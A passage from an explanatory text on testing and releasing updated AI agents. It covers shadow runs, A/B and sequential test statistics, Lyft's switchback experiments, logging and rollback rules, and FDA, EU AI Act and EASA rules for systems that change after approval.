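Held-out cases are also a selection from past traffic. Foundry can build them by filtering out repetitive messages and picking varied conversations. This is a good way to find rare faults, but the average score on these cases does not predict the average on live traffic, where repetitive messages are common.

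In a shadow run, the candidate receives copies of live requests, and the software records its answers without showing them to anyone or carrying out its actions. The vendor Future AGI distinguishes this from a canary release, which serves the candidate's answers to a small percentage of users and can be undone quickly. A shadow run can reveal crashes, slow responses and strange answers at no risk to users, but it roughly doubles the computing cost.

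A shadow run works best for single decisions. In a longer conversation, the user replies to what the live agent wrote, so once the two agents' answers differ, the candidate's next answer no longer fits the conversation. On a drone, a shadow run shows which motor commands the candidate gains would have sent, but not how the drone would have moved. Only a live trial can show that, so choosing the trial settings requires the safety methods described earlier.

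Microsoft leaves much of this process to its customers, who have to provide safe test versions of tools, reviewed labels, the script that applies the release policy, and the routing for the small share of traffic. *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* still listed the optimiser as a preview in August 2026.

Human review also suits changes to instructions better than changes to weights. An engineer can read a revised instruction and object to a sentence, but cannot read a billion revised weights. For a weight update, the reviewer can instead examine the training data, the reward and the test results. Cursor's cycle relied on tests before each release of Composer. Jackson and colleagues do not mention a shadow run or a limited initial release for each checkpoint.

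### How much traffic a comparison needs

An A/B test runs both versions over the same period, so a holiday or an outage affects both groups of users and cannot explain a difference between them. Each user should stay in one group, because someone who switches will react to a mixture of the two versions.

The number of interactions needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² p(1 − p)/Δ²

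Here p is the usual rate of the outcome and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5 per cent significance level, so a change with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have one. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, so the test will detect a true difference of size Δ four times out of five.

Cursor reported a 3.13 per cent fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. If the rate was 20 per cent beforehand (an assumption, since the company did not publish it), this is a fall to 19.37 per cent, and Δ is 0.00626. The formula gives

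n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.16/0.00626² ≈ 64,000

interactions in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

These figures assume independent interactions, but interactions from the same user are correlated because some users complain much more often than others. If each user contributes m interactions with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten interactions per user and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, and the 64,000 becomes about 122,000.

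Testing a change on a small share of traffic can therefore detect only large problems. If an agent handles a million interactions a day, one per cent of its traffic over five hours is about 2,100 interactions. Comparing these with the rest of the traffic would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the complaint rate from 20 to about 22.5 per cent, but would usually miss a rise to 20.5 per cent. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If none occurs in 2,100 independent interactions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 700.

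### Repeated tests and slow decline

A company that releases a version every five hours and tests each one will run about 34 tests a week. If none of the releases has any effect, testing at the 5 per cent significance level will produce an average of about 1.7 false positives a week, half of which will look like improvements. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a given week is 82 per cent.

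Engineers can divide the 5 per cent threshold by 34, which keeps the chance of any false positive in a week below 5 per cent but roughly doubles the traffic each test needs. They can also require each apparent improvement to succeed again in a fresh test. A version with no effect would pass both tests about once in 1,600 attempts, or roughly once a year at 34 tests a week.

A single test has the same problem if engineers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as the result seems significant. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 per cent. Yet waiting for the planned end of the test would be irresponsible if the new version were plainly doing harm.

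Sequential tests allow continuous checking. Suppose that users complain about 20 per cent of the old version's replies, and the engineer wants to catch a rise to 25 per cent. A running score starts at 1. Each complaint multiplies it by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and each reply without a complaint multiplies it by 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375. If the rate is still 20 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1

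so the expected score stays at 1. A score that is never negative and keeps an expected value of 1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can check after every reply and withdraw the version if the score gets there. If the complaint rate really is 25 per cent, this takes around 400 replies, and at 30 per cent it takes around 140.

This simple test assumes that the old version's rate is known and stable. An outage that annoys all users will therefore look like a fault in the candidate. Sequential tests that compare two groups running at the same time avoid this problem, but they need more data.

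Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. If every release raised the complaint rate by 0.1 per cent of its current value, detecting the effect of one release would take about 63 million interactions per group. After four weeks and 134 releases, the rate would have risen from 20 to nearly 23 per cent. Comparing the latest release with a group of users kept on the original version would detect this rise with only about 3,000 interactions per group.

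A control group that stays on the old version for a long time can reveal effects that take weeks to appear, such as users gradually ignoring suggestions. However, its members miss the improvements, and engineers have to keep the old version working. If conditions drift, a difference in performance between the groups may mean that the updates helped or that the old version became outdated. Occasionally giving part of the control group a retrained copy of the old version can help separate these two causes.

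### When users affect one another

An A/B test gives the wrong answer if one user's treatment changes another's outcome. For example, 20 riders might compete for 15 drivers, with half of the riders on a new matching policy that claims drivers slightly faster. All ten riders on the new policy get a ride, while only five of the others do. In the test, the new policy appears to double the success rate. But if everyone used it, there would still be only 15 rides.

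A comparison of the groups can also underestimate a change's benefit. Azagirre and colleagues expected Lyft's learned driver values to distribute drivers better across a whole city, which would help riders in both groups. The comparison would miss this shared benefit.

Lyft instead used switchback tests, which give every driver and rider in a region the same policy at any one time and alternate between two policies. In a simplified version of the schedule, the policy for one hour is chosen at random and the next hour gets the other policy. A week later, each hour gets the policy it did not have the first week.

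| Hour on Monday | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–1 a.m. | Old (random) | New |
| 1–2 a.m. | New | Old |
| 2–3 a.m. | New (random) | Old |
| 3–4 a.m. | Old | New |

Each hour of the week therefore contributes data on both policies, which matters because demand differs between Monday and Friday nights. The draws are separate for each region. Lyft also discarded the data from just before and after each switch, when the effects of the two policies overlap.

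The new policy's effects took two to three hours to settle, so an hour-long window would have recorded mainly the transition. Azagirre and colleagues concluded that they needed windows of more than four hours, unusually long for Lyft, to measure the steady state. With six-hour windows, for example, each region would have only 28 per week, and discarding the first three hours of each would lose half of the data. The experiment lasted a month and covered all of Lyft's regions.

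The number of windows matters more here than the number of rides. A storm affects every ride in its window, so 10,000 rides in one afternoon provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent rides would.

Switchbacks also miss effects that last longer than a window. If drivers work more because a new policy raises their earnings, they will also be available during the old policy's hours, so the comparison won't show the increase. A company can instead assign different policies to whole cities for months, but then it has only a few dozen dissimilar cities to compare.

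### What to log and when to go back

To explain a bad result, an engineer has to know which version of the agent produced it. Each record should identify the versions of the weights, instructions, tools and grader, as well as the region and the test group. It should also contain the agent's input, its action and the outcome, with the time of each, because feedback may arrive after the next release. If the agent learns from its own choices, the record should include the probability the policy gave to the chosen action, because engineers can't correct for old data without it. A separate log should show who or what changed each setting, because, as Microsoft points out, staff, release pipelines and security software may all be able to change the same setting.

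Full records are a privacy risk because they contain users' prompts, retrieved documents and tool call results. Foundry removes private content by default when it turns records into test cases, but the original records still need access controls and a deletion date.

The team should decide before the release which events will reverse it, because people who have spent weeks on a change tend to find reasons to wait. A reasonable set of rules for the refund agent might be:

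| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The candidate breaks a critical rule, such as paying a refund twice | Return all traffic to the old version immediately |
| A sequential test shows that the candidate is worse than the version running beside it | Return its traffic to the old version |
| Both versions get worse together | Keep both and look for an outage or changed traffic |
| Scores stop arriving, or the grader changes | Stop all learning and keep serving the last tested version |
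| A count such as refunds per request drifts over many releases | Pause updates, read transcripts and compare with the control group |

Software can apply the first two rules without a person's approval. Requiring approval makes sense before a change reaches more users, but requiring it before restoring a tested version only prolongs the harm.

The old version also has to work when the team needs it. An old instruction may refer to a tool that no longer exists, or the new version may have stored its memory in a format the old one cannot read. Microsoft advises rehearsing recovery, and counts a backup region as ready only after a team has switched to it. If a system is drifting, its previous setting may have become unsafe, and a backup controller is then the better choice.

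### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback restores the agent's parameters but not the conditions in which they worked. Behdin and colleagues describe deployment mathematically as a process in which no history recurs. The environment's response depends on everything that has happened so far, so a restored policy will operate in an environment that its successor has already changed.

Reversing a change does not by itself undo its effects on users. A person who deleted a health app because its messages were badly timed will not see the better timing that returns the next day. Someone who received poor advice may already have acted on it. If a refund agent paid the wrong amounts, the company has to trace the affected customers and correct each payment, which is possible only if the log records which version of the agent handled each customer.

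Data from a bad version also remains after the version is withdrawn. If the version made users impatient, their reactions will look like evidence about whatever the agent did next. When each checkpoint is the starting point for the next, later versions inherit the fault. With releases every five hours, a fault discovered after three days is already in about 14 later checkpoints. The engineers have to return to the last version before the fault, exclude the contaminated records and repeat any training that used them. They also lose the good changes from those three days.

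Physical effects can be permanent. For example, restoring a drone's gains does not repair a broken rotor. Even without damage, magnets at the Hamburg accelerator did not return exactly to their earlier state.

The main protection against irreversible harm is to release a change to only a few users at first. Suppose a fault does lasting damage in one of every 10,000 interactions and takes three days to discover. An agent with a million interactions a day would cause about 300 cases of damage if the faulty version handled all traffic, but about three if it handled only 1 per cent.

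### Medical devices that change after approval

Regulators have traditionally approved one fixed version of a product. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before selling the modified version. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes together with the original device, so a manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new application for each change.

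Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides for predetermined change control plans for all types of device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI, dating from August 2025 and following a final version issued in December 2024. The plans are optional and the recommendations are not binding. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), which covers all types of device, was still a draft in May 2026.

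FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar by agency staff, explains what a plan should contain. The plan should describe each intended modification, whether software or a person will make it, and whether it will be made on every device or only at certain sites. It should include a protocol that specifies how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain and evaluate the model, and deliver the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. Finally, it should assess the benefits and risks of each modification alone and of all of them together.

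One of FDA's examples is a system that highlights possible cancers in live images. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. A retrained version processes images 20 per cent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The manufacturer then wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan does not cover this change, which could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so it requires a new application. A planned change that fails to meet its acceptance criteria also falls outside the plan.

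FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the original device. This guards against a slow decline over many releases.

A plan may include automatic updates, but FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for them and discussing them with the agency early. It also recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and describing each implemented change in the device's labelling. Periodic retraining fits these conditions much better than releasing a new version every five hours. An engine that adjusts one value within a set range might also qualify, because the manufacturer can test the whole range before approval.

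### The EU AI Act and aviation

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or allocates work according to workers' behaviour, but not normally a code-suggestion tool. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for such a modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial.

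This allows learning in operation, but only within limits that the provider has described. An optimisation engine that can rewrite its own tools would be hard to describe in enough detail. Under Article 25, a company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. A customer could do this by connecting an optimisation engine to a purchased product.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. For example, a hiring system that wrongly rejects most applicants from one college will rarely learn how they would have performed, so it is unlikely to correct the mistake from its own data. Random exploration could supply the missing evidence, but the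 trials would be decisions about people's jobs.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, it set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk duties and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers therefore need to check the current consolidated text for the deadline that applies.

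The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to civil aviation, which has its own rules, but EU lawmakers must take those requirements into account when writing aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its scope is limited to models that are trained offline and stay frozen after approval, so it does not cover learning in operation. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

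Aircraft makers can still use operating data to train a better model on the ground. Before an aircraft flies with the new model, they have to treat it as a change to the approved design and provide new evidence that it is safe.
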